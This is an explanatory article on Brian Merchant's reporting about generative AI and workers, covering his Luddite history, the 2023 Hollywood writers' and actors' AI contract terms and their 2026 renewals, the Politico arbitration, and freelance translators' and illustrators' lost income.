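# Brian Merchant's coverage of generative AI, creative workers and the 2023 Hollywood strikes

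## Brian Merchant and his Luddite argument about automation

Brian Merchant is a technology journalist in Los Angeles who writes about automation as a contest between workers and employers over who controls machines. Since 2023 his main subject has been generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video after training on large collections of existing work. He reports mostly on how it affects people who write, draw, translate and perform for a living.

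Merchant was a senior editor at Motherboard, VICE's technology site, and wrote *The One Device* (2017), a history of the iPhone, before the Los Angeles Times made him its technology columnist. His second book, *Blood in the Machine: The Origins of the Rebellion Against Big Tech*, came out on 26 September 2023, in the last days of the Hollywood writers' strike. The Times laid him off the following January, after a year in the job. He then became journalist in residence at the AI Now Institute, which studies AI policy, as Talking Biz News reported. In November 2024 the institute published his report on the business models of AI companies. Most of his reporting now appears in his newsletter, also called *Blood in the Machine*. The newsletter, which he writes for "everyone Silicon Valley is happening to", has over 45,000 subscribers.

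A text generator such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, works by predicting words. In training, the program estimates the next word in passages from a huge body of human writing and checks each estimate against the actual word. An automatic procedure then adjusts billions of numerical settings, called weights, to make that word slightly more likely. After trillions of these corrections, the program can continue almost any text plausibly. Developers then train it further on which answers people prefer, and they train newer models to work through problems in steps. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, a February 2026 article in a newsletter on AI policy, describes these stages. Image generators learn in a comparable way from pictures and their captions. Much of the training material is published work by people in the same trades that now compete with the software,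 which is why copyright became one of their defences.

### What the Luddites opposed

The Luddites were English textile workers who, from 1811, broke machines that employers used to cut wages and replace skilled labour. The movement began in Nottingham and spread to Yorkshire and the north-west. "Luddite" now means someone who fears technology or fails to understand it, and Merchant wants to overturn that meaning. Merchant (2023) wrote that most Luddites were skilled machine operators who worked at home or in small shops and kept their own hours. His essay appeared in the Washington Post as *I’ve always loved tech. Now, I’m a Luddite*, and a South African paper reprinted it as *Why we should all be Luddites*.

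His clearest example is the wide frame, which Bateman and Merchant (2026) discuss in *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy*, a podcast episode from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A knitter on the older stocking frame made a stocking in one piece. The wide frame let a less skilled worker quickly make pieces of cloth and stitch them into a stocking, but the seam soon gave way. It allowed employers to hire cheaper labour and sell a worse stocking for less money, though it was no great technical advance.

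The cloth trade also had laws requiring entrants to serve a seven-year apprenticeship and goods to meet quality standards, but the new factory owners ignored them on the ground that times had changed. The cloth workers first asked Parliament to enforce the existing law, set a minimum wage and stop employers from paying in goods instead of money. Some proposed a tax on machine-made cloth to support workers. Parliament turned them down and repealed the old regulations. In Merchant's telling, the raids followed from that refusal. Bands of workers sent threatening letters in the name of the mythical Ned Ludd, then broke into the factories of the employers they hated most and smashed only the machines they blamed for taking their living. In March 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. The government sent troops, and scores of Luddites were killed in the fighting or hanged.

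On this reading, the factory was a worse enemy than the machine. The factory took people from their homes and turned artisans into "hands", according to *Rage against the machine*, CPA Canada's review of the book.

Merchant's history is openly partisan. The New York Times's reviewer, whose piece also ran in Business Standard as *The Luddites of Big Tech*, found him keen to present the Luddites as early trade unionists rather than violent revolutionaries. A reviewer on Portside, a site that collects left-wing writing, remarked on anachronisms such as "startup". Merchant also attributes the uprising partly to Britain's trade restrictions during the Napoleonic Wars, which cut cloth makers off from American buyers. Lost exports would have lowered wages even without wide frames, so the misery of 1811 is weaker evidence about automation than it appears from the story of the stockings.

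### From wide frames to generative AI

Merchant's argument about AI begins with the employer's power to choose. The owner of a machine decides what to make with it, who will run it, and what their hours and pay will be. Merchant sees the same choice in Uber. In his view, the company gained less from satellite navigation than from claiming to be a software company exempt from taxi rules, much as a mill owner once claimed exemption from the apprenticeship laws.

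In *What Now, Humanist?*, a critical review of the book, Jennifer Delton points out that in Merchant's own history many factory owners wanted to honour the customary terms they had with their workers, but those who refused the machines lost the market to those who bought them. Competition left individual employers little choice, but Parliament had a good deal, since a wage floor or a quality standard binds every competitor at once, and the cloth workers had asked for such rules. Merchant's claim about choice therefore holds up better for legislators and industry-wide agreements than for individual employers.

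A tool can weaken a skilled worker's bargaining position without matching that worker's skill. Suppose an employee earns $1,000 for work worth $1,500 to a company, which leaves the company $500 ahead. Software then appears that delivers 60 per cent of that value, $900, at a cost of $100, which would leave the company $800 ahead. The employee is still far better at the job, but at any wage above $700 the company would gain more from the software. The manager can point this out when the employee asks for a raise, and pay can fall by 30 per cent without anyone losing a job.

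In *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, a mid-2026 interview with Kelly Hayes, Merchant argued that a boss will always use AI as leverage, whatever the software can do. A company can also automate a job, find that the result is poor, and hire people back as cheaper contractors. Deskilling, which means reorganising a job so that it needs less skill, also lets a company pay less. Once a translator's work consists of correcting a machine's draft, management has a reason to call the work simpler and lower the rate.

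Such a threat works only if people believe it, so Merchant examines how AI companies talk. OpenAI's charter defines its goal, artificial general intelligence, as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Merchant reads this as a sales pitch promising investors that the technology will get rid of labour costs. An executive who has heard for three years that such systems are inevitable can use that claim to justify cutting jobs. The layoffs then look like an adjustment to technology rather than someone's decision. Merchant reminded Bateman that even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has spoken of "AI washing", in which companies blame AI for layoffs they had other reasons to make.

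Nobody knows how common this is. American employers announced more than 150,000 layoffs in October 2025, the most in any October in over two decades, and companies publicly blamed AI. According to MIT FutureTech's *Here’s a glimmer of hope about AI and jobs* (2025), it was too soon to tell how much AI was responsible. Merchant's point about permission holds only if a fair share of such cuts had other causes.

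He found more support in employees' reviews of their employers on Glassdoor. *Why office workers are turning against AI* (Merchant, 2026) discusses the site's analysis of reviews that mentioned AI, of which 81 per cent were positive about it in 2019 and only 43 per cent in 2026. People at director level or above were the happiest with it, while 98 per cent of insurance claims adjusters' comments were negative. Merchant concluded that feelings about AI at work depend on how much power a person has there. A boss chooses when to use the software and is rarely held responsible for its mistakes, whereas an accountant has to answer for all of them. The pattern mostly fits, although software engineers and recruiters also leaned positive and few of them run companies. The fall since 2019 is harder to interpret, because "AI" in a review from that year, three years before ChatGPT, meant a different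 kind of product.

Merchant concludes that workers need a say over whether and how an employer introduces a tool. In one of Current Affairs' *Articles in Tech*, he says Luddism is about "questioning who machinery serves". In the 2023 essay, he called for antitrust enforcement, social protection and regulation of how a few investors steer technology, but he put most trust in organised labour. He gave Bateman the example of the PEN Guild, the union of journalists at the news company Politico. Its contract requires management to give notice and negotiate before introducing AI that seriously affects members' work. Merchant said management broke this clause and the union challenged the breach. He thought this was far from ideal, but a place to start.

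### Hagen Blix on wages and productivity

The cognitive scientist Hagen Blix went further than Merchant, arguing in an interview with him that AI depresses wages more than it raises productivity. This claim is part of a wider thesis in *Why We Fear AI*, where Blix and Glimmer contend that nightmares about intelligent machines are really fears about capitalism.

Merchant's argument would still hold if AI greatly raised productivity, since workers can lose bargaining power while output grows, but Blix's would not. The difference matters because employers or governments could use the extra output to compensate the people who lose by AI. If AI only lowers pay, the employer saves what the worker loses, and there is nothing extra to share.

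Some evidence fits the productivity half of the claim. Victor Tangermann (2026), in *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity*, reported that more than 90 per cent of executives in a survey saw no effect of AI on employment, and almost as many saw none on labour productivity. But Stanford economists found in payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the fields most exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent in just over a year, as Garrison Lovely reported in Jacobin's *The Bosses’ Oldest Dream* (2026). These findings can both be true, because young workers in exposed fields are a small part of most companies' staff. Neither measures wages, which are central to Blix's claim.

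### Objections and Merchant's replies

Bateman raised a version of the oldest answer to the Luddites, that mechanisation made later generations far richer. He said he could imagine a world in which regulators had kept Uber out, but could hardly imagine one in which people still made textiles at home, because factories were so much more productive. Merchant replied that factories could have been introduced on other terms, with machinery in workshops under workers' control, though he granted that this might not have led to the same level of mass production. He also agreed that conditions have improved since the first decades of industry, but credited this largely to unions and to limits on child labour and working hours, which workers had to fight for.

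The timing of the gains from automation supports Merchant's argument. In 1792 a handloom weaver in Bolton could expect six shillings a day. By 1826 the same trade paid less than six shillings for a week of sixteen-hour days. A slump after the wars with France made matters worse, but thirty-four years is most of a working life, and the long-run gains came too late for those weavers. Merchant is less convincing on the size of the gains, because he does not estimate how much cheap cloth or later growth would have been lost in his gentler industrial revolution.

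The other difficulty for Merchant's argument is that automation can benefit consumers. Professional interpreters are expensive and hard to schedule, and they tire so quickly that a client sometimes has to hire two. Bateman would welcome a good translation device, and asked whether the real conflict was between workers and consumers. Merchant had no objection to software that serves people who would never have hired anyone, such as a tourist ordering ramen in Japan, but admitted that he did not have the answer when it undercuts an existing trade. He argued that today's prices are misleading because investors' money lets AI companies run at a loss, as Uber did until it had squeezed out competitors and could raise fares. This is a serious point, but it depends on AI prices going up later. Merchant also replied that the world would be better with less "cheap crap", but that is a matter of taste,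 and Bateman had just admitted to leaving a neighbourhood co-op he loved for a cheaper supermarket.

Rapid progress in AI raises a different doubt. Transformer accused left-wing critics of dismissing the technology as autocomplete or a con, and of believing both that bosses will replace workers with it and that it cannot do the work. Its targets included Alex Hanna, who co-wrote *The AI Con* and whom Merchant interviewed that September. Introducing the interview in *The real AI jobs apocalypse*, Merchant (2026) said that AI was mostly making workers miserable instead of replacing tens of millions of them. But he does not call the software useless. He told Bateman that it can plainly write code, and in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, Merchant (2026) described the technology as sophisticated and potentially disruptive, especially in cybersecurity. The contradiction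 does not trouble him much either, since software that is worse than a worker can still lower that worker's pay.

His idea of "doom marketing" is harder to defend. He argues that AI companies warn of human extinction partly to impress investors, customers and governments with the power of their products. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, saying that almost everyone at the leading laboratories saw a decent chance of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade. Two more researchers left their companies, and several who stayed said they shared the worry. Those who resigned were not selling anything. Merchant accepts that many in the industry have held this belief for years, and in *AI may “kill all humans,” industry leaders say* (2026) he asked why companies that hold it keep building AI.

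Delton drew the opposite conclusion from the same fears. She asked why a union or a democratic collective would handle the technology more safely than a corporation if its inventors think the technology itself is dangerous. Merchant answers that AI systems have done harm because people programmed and directed them to. But he had told Hayes that nobody can fully control a language model and that these models sometimes behave in ways their programmers don't expect.

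Better software also threatens his remedy, perhaps more than his diagnosis. In the example above, the company still wants the employee at $700. If the software delivered the full $1,500 of value for the same $100, the employee could compete only by working for $100, and a strike would cost the company very little. Workers can bargain for a say over AI only while their employer needs them. Delton points out that American unions are already weaker than at any time since Congress guaranteed their rights in 1935, and Merchant agrees that they have been losing power for half a century.

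## The 2023 Hollywood strikes and the AI contracts that followed

On 2 May 2023 the Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union of US film and television writers, went on strike against the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios and streaming companies. SAG-AFTRA, the union of screen actors, voice actors and other performers, was on strike from July to November. Both disputes were mostly about pay, especially low pay from streaming, but the unions also wanted rules for generative AI, as ChatGPT had been released five months before the writers' strike began.

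In the first days of the strike, Merchant asked writers on the picket line outside 20th Century Studios how they felt about AI. His Los Angeles Times column *Your boss wants AI to replace you* appeared on 11 May. Matt Nicholas, a 30-year-old guild member, swore at ChatGPT. He had heard executives call AI the future, and he expected them to generate a script, however shoddy, and hire writers to rewrite it for less money. Another writer, Nastassja Kayln, called AI "the shoe that's about to drop" and expected the same to happen in other industries.

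According to a table of the negotiations that the WGA (2023) drew up the day before the strike, the guild had asked that AI not write or rewrite scripts, that studios not use its output as source material, and that nobody train AI on work covered by the contract. The AMPTP rejected all three proposals and offered annual meetings to discuss advances in technology. Merchant saw that reply as a warning and the strike as a model for other workers, and he urged them to refuse cheap AI that lets executives drive down wages.

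### How a generated script could cut a writer's pay

Nicholas's prediction follows from how the guild's contract sets screenwriters' pay. Each kind of job has a minimum fee, and reworking an existing script pays far less than writing a new one. The WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2021) lists the rates in force until the strike. For a film costing $5 million or more, a writer earned at least $111,694 for an original screenplay, not counting a treatment (a prose outline of the story), and at least $40,622 for a rewrite.

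If a studio generates a complete script with AI and gives it to a writer to fix, and the job counts as a rewrite, the studio saves $71,072, almost two-thirds of the fee. The writer may still do just as much work, since fixing a bad script can take longer than writing a new one.

Calling the generated script "source material", as Nicholas expected the studios to do, would not by itself have produced the lower fee. In guild contracts, source material is an existing work that a writer adapts, such as a novel. The adapted screenplay counts as non-original, and the minimum for one was $91,382. The writer can also lose credit and "separated rights", which belong to the writer of an original story and bring payments for sequels, among other things. The rewrite fee depends on "assigned material", a script or story that the company gives the writer to work on. A rule covering only source material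 would have protected the writer's credit but still let studios pay the lower rewrite fee.

### The writers' contract

The two sides reached a tentative deal on 24 September, after 146 days, and the strike formally ended after 148. Merchant (2023) declared in *The writers’ strike was the first workplace battle between humans and AI* that the humans had won. In The Star's reprint of the column, *Humans vs AI*, he credited good organising, SAG-AFTRA's support and blunders by studio executives, but above all the writers' refusal to let bosses exploit them with AI.

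Merchant declared victory quickly, when by his own account details were still scarce and he was relying on the guild's triumphant tone. He was right that AI had caught the public's attention. Fortune's *Generative AI Hollywood screenwriters deal hints at future labor battles* (2023) also judged that no issue had resonated more. But AI took up only one row of the guild's two-page table. The rest covered pay, staffing, residuals (payments when a show is reused) and benefits. The guild valued its proposals at $429 million a year and the studios' offer at $86 million. It is hard to know how much of the victory to credit to the fight over AI.

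The deal's terms support Merchant's account of the rewrite scheme, at least. The full text, the WGA's *2023 MBA MOA* (2023), added an Article 72 on generative AI to the guild's contract. The article's first rule is that software, because it is not a person, cannot be a "writer", and its output cannot be "literary material", the contract's term for what writers produce.

Under Paragraph C, a company cannot pay a writer less for working from AI text. A company that gives a writer unpublished AI text as the basis for a script must disclose where the text came from. The text does not count as assigned material when the company calculates the writer's pay, or as source material when credit is determined, and it cannot disqualify the writer from separated rights.

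One example in the contract is almost exactly the case Nicholas described. A company generates a screenplay and tells Writer A to rewrite it. The company must pay the screenplay minimum plus the supplement for a job with no assigned material. At the old rates, those were $91,382 and $20,312, a total of $111,694, the same as for an original screenplay. If the company later hires Writer B to revise Writer A's version, it can pay Writer B the rewrite fee, because there is now a human script to rewrite.

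Writers may use AI if the company consents, and must then follow the company's policies. The company cannot require them to write with a program such as ChatGPT, although it can require them to use a plagiarism detector.

Article 72 protects writers' pay but does not forbid a studio to generate scripts with AI. If the studio hires a writer to work on a generated script, it saves nothing on that writer's minimum fee. The WGA (2023) states in its summary that AI "can't write or rewrite literary material", but this is true largely by definition, since nothing that AI writes qualifies as literary material.

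The protections are weaker when writers use AI themselves. If the company has agreed, the resulting script counts as human work. A studio could therefore hire one willing writer to produce a quick AI-assisted draft, then pay everyone who revises it the rewrite rate. It would still owe the first writer the full minimum, so it would mostly save time.

The guild did not win its third demand, on AI training. Each side reserved its legal rights, and the guild can still argue that using members' scripts to train AI breaks the contract or the law. The contract also kept the studios' meetings, now held at least twice a year if the guild asks for them.

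The AMPTP's bargaining for all the major studios together matters as much as any clause in the deal. Delton had objected to Merchant that competition forces each employer to adopt the cheaper machine. Under a joint agreement, no major studio can undercut another by paying a rewrite fee for a generated script, though a producer outside the agreement still can.

### Techdirt's objection

Techdirt's *The Writers’ Strike Makes Sense; Their Demands About AI, However, Do Not*, published in May 2023, supported the writers on pay but called them "dead wrong" about AI. Its author had spent weeks or months writing loglines, treatments and lists of story beats by hand, and could now produce them with ChatGPT in three minutes. The author compared the guild to someone who sees the first aeroplane and wants to ban flying because road trips are more fun. The author also cited the British print unions, whose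 year-long strike in 1986 against computers that let journalists enter their own text changed nothing. The author concluded that if AI does a writer's job better, the writer should lose the job.

*My history with AI* (August, 2023), written while August sat on the guild's negotiating committee, explained that the guild's proposal was meant to keep AI text from counting as literary or source material, terms that decide who gets credit and pay. Comparing the proposal to a ban misses that purpose. Techdirt's complaint that the union would not let writers use the new tool was a fair reading of the guild's blunt one-line demand, but the contract lets a writer use AI with the company's consent.

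One of Techdirt's readers gave a better answer than the guild's slogans did. The reader pointed out that studios already hired half a dozen writers for four weeks to come up with ideas, then dismissed them and left one person to write the scripts. With AI and no conditions on its use, the four weeks would become two. A tool that saves time therefore threatens anyone who is paid for their time. The contract addresses this in its staffing rules. A series of seven to twelve episodes must have at least five writers, unless a single writer does every episode. In a room set up before a series order, at least three senior writers must get ten consecutive weeks of work. These rules may protect more jobs from AI than Article 72 does, though they don't mention AI.

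Techdirt's author partly agreed about the money, and suggested in the comments that writers should get a percentage of every film they work on. A harder challenge in the same comments is that if AI can one day make a hundred films in an afternoon at no cost, and two of them are hits, the competition will come from outside Hollywood. A minimum fee cannot help a writer whose employer is losing its audience to companies that employ no writers. The guild's contract does not solve that problem, and it is difficult to see how any contract could.

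### Actors and video game performers

Actors faced a different problem because a studio can copy the performer as well as the work. Their 2023 agreement covers digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a real performer's voice or likeness. The law firm DLA Piper (2023) explained that the agreement separates "employment-based" replicas from "independently created" ones. A studio makes an employment-based replica with the performer's participation, for instance by scanning an actor on set, and an independently created one from existing material, such as old footage.

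Both kinds require informed consent and payment, and the rule covers dead performers as well as living ones, according to SAG-AFTRA's (2023) list of gains. Without the rule on existing material, a studio could have avoided asking for consent by never bringing the actor in.

The agreement also covers synthetic performers, which are AI-generated characters that do not copy one particular person. If a producer prompts an AI system with an actor's name and features, and the result has recognisably that actor's eyes, ears, nose or mouth, the actor has a right to refuse. This protects famous actors' likenesses much better than it protects actors' jobs, because a background actor may lose work to a synthetic crowd that resembles no real actor, and the right to refuse would not apply. Members approved the agreement on 5 December with 78.33 per cent of the vote.

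Merchant's September column mentions the actors mainly as the writers' allies. He thought their support was one reason the writers won, which is plausible, since the actors' walkout stopped productions that already had finished scripts.

Video game performers work under a separate SAG-AFTRA contract, and they struck from 26 July 2024 until the union suspended the strike on 11 June 2025. AI was the main sticking point. The union wanted protection for everyone whose voice or movement a game company records, including stunt performers whose faces never appear, and it objected that the companies' offer would let them treat some of this work as mere data. The contract that members ratified in July 2025 requires consent and disclosure for digital replicas. It also lets performers suspend their consent during a strike, so companies cannot keep generating new lines from their voices. This matters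 to Merchant's argument because a strike loses much of its force if the employer can use digital replicas of the strikers. His reporting on games for Wired in the summer of 2024 was about artists rather than performers.

In May 2025, during that strike, SAG-AFTRA filed an unfair labour practice charge over an AI version of Darth Vader's voice in the game Fortnite. The family of James Earl Jones, who created the voice, had agreed to its use, but the union complained that the company had replaced the work of living voice actors without bargaining over it. The dispute showed that one person's consent to a replica can take work from others, who get a say only through a collective rule.

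### The 2026 renewals

Both 2023 contracts have expired, and the unions replaced them without striking. The writers' new agreement runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030. It keeps every AI protection from 2023, according to the WGA's summary (2026), so the rewrite scheme remains blocked. The WGA's *2026 Schedule of Minimums* (2026) shows that the gap between the two fees has grown along with the minimums.

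| Minimum fee, film costing $5 million or more | May 2022 to May 2023 | May 2026 to May 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Original screenplay, no treatment | $111,694 | $126,899 |
| Page-one rewrite | no separate rate | $57,500 |
| Rewrite | $40,622 | $46,152 |

The page-one rewrite is a new category for a writer who replaces all or nearly all of an existing script. Writers who revise human work earn more under it, but only if their contract uses the term. Pay also depends heavily on disclosure. A studio that passed off a generated script as a human one could pay $46,152 or $57,500 for work that should cost it $126,899, and the writer might never know. WGAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the guild's eastern branch, asks members to get in touch if an employer gives them AI material or asks them to use AI, and enforcement relies heavily on such reports.

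The one new AI clause in the full agreement (WGA, 2026) requires a company to notify the guild in writing if it licenses writers' work for training an AI system, and to meet to discuss the licence if the guild asks. The talks can cover payment to writers, "if any". The clause applies only when an unaffiliated company pays for the licence and the system is commercially available to the public. A studio that trains its own private model on its own scripts does not have to tell the guild under this clause. The clause also does not give writers a veto or a guaranteed share of the money.

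That gives the guild little of what it first demanded in 2023. In December 2024 it also wrote to the heads of seven studios, urging them to stop AI companies from taking writers' work. Writers needed the studios' help because the studios usually own the copyright in the scripts. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* noted how little the summary included about AI.

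The guild was also worried about its health fund, which was short of money partly because there were fewer jobs. The new contract should bring the fund at least $321 million in extra contributions. Most minimums rose by only 1.5 per cent in the first year, compared with 5 per cent in 2023. The contract lasts four years instead of the usual three, after the studios pushed for five. Screen Daily reported that 4,738 members voted, down from about 9,000 in 2023, and that 90.38 per cent approved the contract. The writers kept what they had won, which is an achievement in a shrinking industry, but they have little room to reopen the AI terms before 2030.

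SAG-AFTRA got more on AI. Its four-year agreement took effect on 1 July 2026 and raises minimum pay by 3 per cent a year, according to Screen Global Production's *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (2026). It also covers synthetic performers that resemble no particular person, the best known of which by then was Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress". TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* described a memorandum in which producers say they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film.

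A statement of intention would be weak protection by itself, but the contract also provides for arbitration. According to the news report *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*, the union argued that the two together would confine AI performers to a few unusual cases. Much depends on what an arbitrator will accept as value. A character no human could play would be easy to justify, but working actors have most reason to fear synthetic extras used merely for convenience. Members approved the contract with 91.4 per cent of the vote, on a turnout of 19.3 per cent.

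### The Politico ruling

Journalists have already taken a dispute over a similar clause to arbitration. This was the dispute between Politico and the PEN Guild that Merchant described to Bateman. Politico had published AI-generated live summaries during the 2024 Democratic convention and vice-presidential debate, and had given paying subscribers a tool that generated policy reports. In late 2025 the arbitrator found that Politico had broken the contract, and Merchant reported the decision in his newsletter as a victory for the journalists.

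The Politico ruling is stronger evidence for Merchant's view than the Hollywood contracts are, because Politico had already gone ahead with its AI products and an outsider ruled against it. The contract did not prohibit either product, but it gave the journalists a right to negotiate first and required human oversight of the kind their own work receives. The ruling also came slowly, about fifteen months after the first convention summaries appeared. Politico's readers used the software during that time, while its journalists argued over whether they should have been consulted.

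## Translators, illustrators and copywriters without union contracts

Unlike Politico's journalists, most translators, illustrators and copywriters have no union contract to enforce, and many are freelancers who negotiate each job alone. In 2025 Merchant began to collect their experiences in *AI Killed My Job*, a series in his newsletter. He made an open call for people whose work AI had changed or ended, and edited the replies into first-person accounts. Many contributors stayed anonymous, which protects people who still depend on the clients they describe but makes their figures hard to check. The instalment on translators appeared in August, followed by visual artists in September and copywriters in December. By the following summer he had interviewed hundreds of workers, according to the introduction to his conversation with Bateman.

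In May 2023, two years before the series, the artist Molly Crabapple and the Center for Artistic Inquiry and Reporting published an open letter asking newsrooms and publishers to pledge not to use AI illustration. The pledge would bind only those who signed it, and illustrators without a union contract could not take a magazine to arbitration for breaking it.

Merchant's 2024 investigation for Wired, *AI Is Already Taking Jobs in the Video Game Industry*, covered artists who had staff jobs but little more protection. A pseudonymous artist at the games company Activision told him that layoffs had hit 2D artists especially hard, and that the company then made the remaining concept artists use AI.

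### The accounts in the series

A copywriting agency's income fell from about $600,000 a year to under $10,000, a drop of more than 98 per cent. A technical translator had earned about €8,000 by August 2025, a pace of €12,000 to €14,000 for the full year.

To his credit, Merchant also published accounts that fit the series' title less well. One illustrator's income had not changed. One translator had the best year of their career in 2024, the second full year after the release of ChatGPT. A group of editors who worked on metadata, the descriptive text that makes a catalogue searchable, lost the writing part of their work to India, so at least some of their loss was due to cheaper labour abroad rather than AI.

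Such a series can't show how common ruin is, because the contributors volunteered. Suppose AI had put 500 of a trade's 10,000 freelancers out of business. If one in ten of them replied to Merchant, and one in a thousand of the others, he would receive about sixty replies. Five out of six would describe ruin, even though 95 per cent of the trade was still in business.

The accounts are also weak evidence of why people lost work. Clients who stop hiring a freelancer seldom explain why, and a freelancer who has just read about ChatGPT may assume it is the reason. Some people whose employers engaged in the "AI washing" that Merchant criticises will repeat to him, in good faith, the employer's claim that AI was the cause.

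First-person accounts are much better evidence of how an arrangement works than of how common it is. A translator knows what an agency offered last year, what it offers now and what it asks for in return. If translators in different countries and fields describe the same change in agencies' terms, the bias in who wrote in matters less, because it affects how common the change seems, not whether it happens.

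### Post-editing

Translators describe a shift to post-editing, in which they revise a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch. An agency that used to send a freelancer the original text now runs it through translation software first, and the freelancer has to check the result, correct it and make it read well. The agency usually pays a lower rate for this because it assumes the work is quicker.

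Post-editing lowers a translator's hourly pay unless the work goes fast enough to make up for the lower rate. If it pays a quarter of the translation rate, the translator has to work four times as fast to earn the same per hour. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, a 2026 newsletter based partly on interviews with translators, gives two examples of rate cuts. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles from English to Czech, said a big agency had cut its pay from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. A translator of legal, financial and academic texts said agencies in her field had cut their rates per word by about half.

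| Case | Post-editing rate as a share of the old rate | Speed needed to keep the same hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 25% | 4 times |
| Subtitles, $5 cut to $1.50 a minute | 30% | 3.3 times |
| Legal, financial and academic texts | about 50% | 2 times |

Subtitlers who once earned $200 for a 40-minute episode now earn $60. If the episode took eight hours to translate, the subtitler made $25 an hour, and would now have to finish the post-editing in two hours and 24 minutes to match that rate. If post-editing takes four hours, the subtitler is twice as productive but earns $15 an hour, 40 per cent less. Blix's claim that AI lowers wages more than it raises productivity would not describe this case, because output per hour has doubled. The agency and its clients have kept all of the gain, along with some of the subtitler's old pay.

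The translators doubt that machine translation brings much of a gain. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese in Taiwan, said that a thorough check means reading the source and the machine's version side by side and questioning both. He considered this two or three times harder than translating, and said it paid half as much. At that rate, his hourly pay would halve even if checking took no longer than translating.

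Low rates for post-editing push translators to check machine translations less carefully, since working faster protects their hourly pay. Many experienced translators told the Financial Times that they refuse post-editing, and less skilled people take their places. This is deskilling in two senses, since the task needs less invention than before and the people doing it know less. It may also weaken the case for employing anyone, because a beginner's hurried check adds little. Some companies have begun to skip the check and publish the machine translation as it is.

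Translators faced similar pressure from software before generative AI. Translation memory stores past translations and suggests them when a similar sentence comes up. Latin American Literature Today's *Are Translators Necessary* (2025) describes how agencies first presented it as a convenience, then made translators use it and lowered the rate per word because the work was supposedly faster. The essay also argues that working with the software taught translators to settle for work that was merely "good enough".

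### The "good enough" principle

Merchant's "good enough" principle is that AI output displaces workers when buyers accept it as adequate and cheap, even if it is worse. In translation, the buyer often cannot judge the quality. A streaming company that commissions Czech subtitles may have nobody on the project who reads Czech. It can easily compare prices, but it won't notice a ruined joke. Czech viewers will, though few of them will cancel a subscription over it.

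Illustration is different because everyone who sees an advertisement can form an opinion of the picture. The illustrator Ollie Hirst, quoted in Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration*, said clients who bought AI images had faced a huge backlash. In the same article, Paul Ryding said he was busier than at any time in his 25 years as a freelancer and was turning projects down. Neither one busy illustrator nor one ruined translator proves much about a whole trade, but the principle should apply less where the audience can see the difference and objects to it.

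The principle is hard to test by watching what people buy, because whenever a client chooses the machine's output, one can say it was good enough, whatever its quality. Merchant's claim that buyers accept worse work therefore needs separate evidence that the work is worse.

The translators in Merchant's instalment considered machine translation mediocre and said it had barely improved. The claim about improvement was already doubtful when the instalment appeared. The Conference on Machine Translation has compared systems every year for two decades. In 2025 its organisers picked harder texts, had professionals mark the errors, and subtitled their findings *Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets*. They would hardly have needed harder texts if the systems had not improved. The translators may still have described their own work accurately, since a post-editor sees the output of whichever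 program the agency bought, and an agency that is cutting costs may not buy the best one. Quality also varies with the language and the kind of text.

If the best systems now match a professional on routine work, part of Merchant's argument no longer holds. The comparison with the wide frame fails, because that machine made stockings that fell apart, while these translations would be as good as a professional's. Buyers would no longer be settling for less, and readers would lose nothing. Merchant also describes post-editing as a way to pay skilled people less for work that still needs their skill. If the drafts need no correction, post-editing is only a temporary step before buyers stop employing people for this work.

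If machine translation were excellent, the harm to translators would be greater, and the question of who keeps the savings would remain. Someone who spent twenty years learning to translate contracts is no better off losing the work to a good machine than to a bad one. The remedy would change, though, because complaints about shoddy output would not persuade clients or legislators. Translators would have a better case for compensation or retraining than for keeping the machine out.

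### What surveys of illustrators add

In autumn 2026 the Association of Illustrators, a British trade body, published a larger body of evidence on Merchant's subject, a survey of 549 illustrators. The Beijing newspaper 新京报 (2026) summarised the results in *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会*. Forty-six per cent said they had lost work because a client chose generative AI, up from 32 per cent the year before. More than half said their income from illustration had fallen in the past year. Among those who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate the cost, over half put it at £2,500 or more for the year, and nearly a quarter at £10,000 or more.

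The answers about working conditions support Merchant more directly than the headline figure does. Some 62 per cent had received AI images from a client in a brief or a board of visual references, and 36 per cent had been asked to copy, alter or redraw an AI image, which is similar to translators' post-editing of machine output. Corrêa de Brito (2026), in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*, noted that comics artists were getting such jobs too. Among illustrators, 31 per cent reported pressure to accept lower fees and 27 per cent reported pressure to accept shorter deadlines.

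These respondents also selected themselves. In its call for responses, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, the Association of Illustrators said the results would inform campaigning and asked people to share the survey with their networks. Unlike Merchant's title, the call invited illustrators whom AI had not affected. The association also said that more responses would make the evidence stronger, which is only partly true, because a larger sample reduces random error but not the bias that arises when people with a grievance are more eager to reply.

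The rise from 32 to 46 per cent also needs careful reading because the question, as reported, was whether an illustrator had ever lost work this way. Anyone who answered yes in 2025 should answer yes in every later survey, so the figure can keep rising even in a year when fewer commissions are lost.

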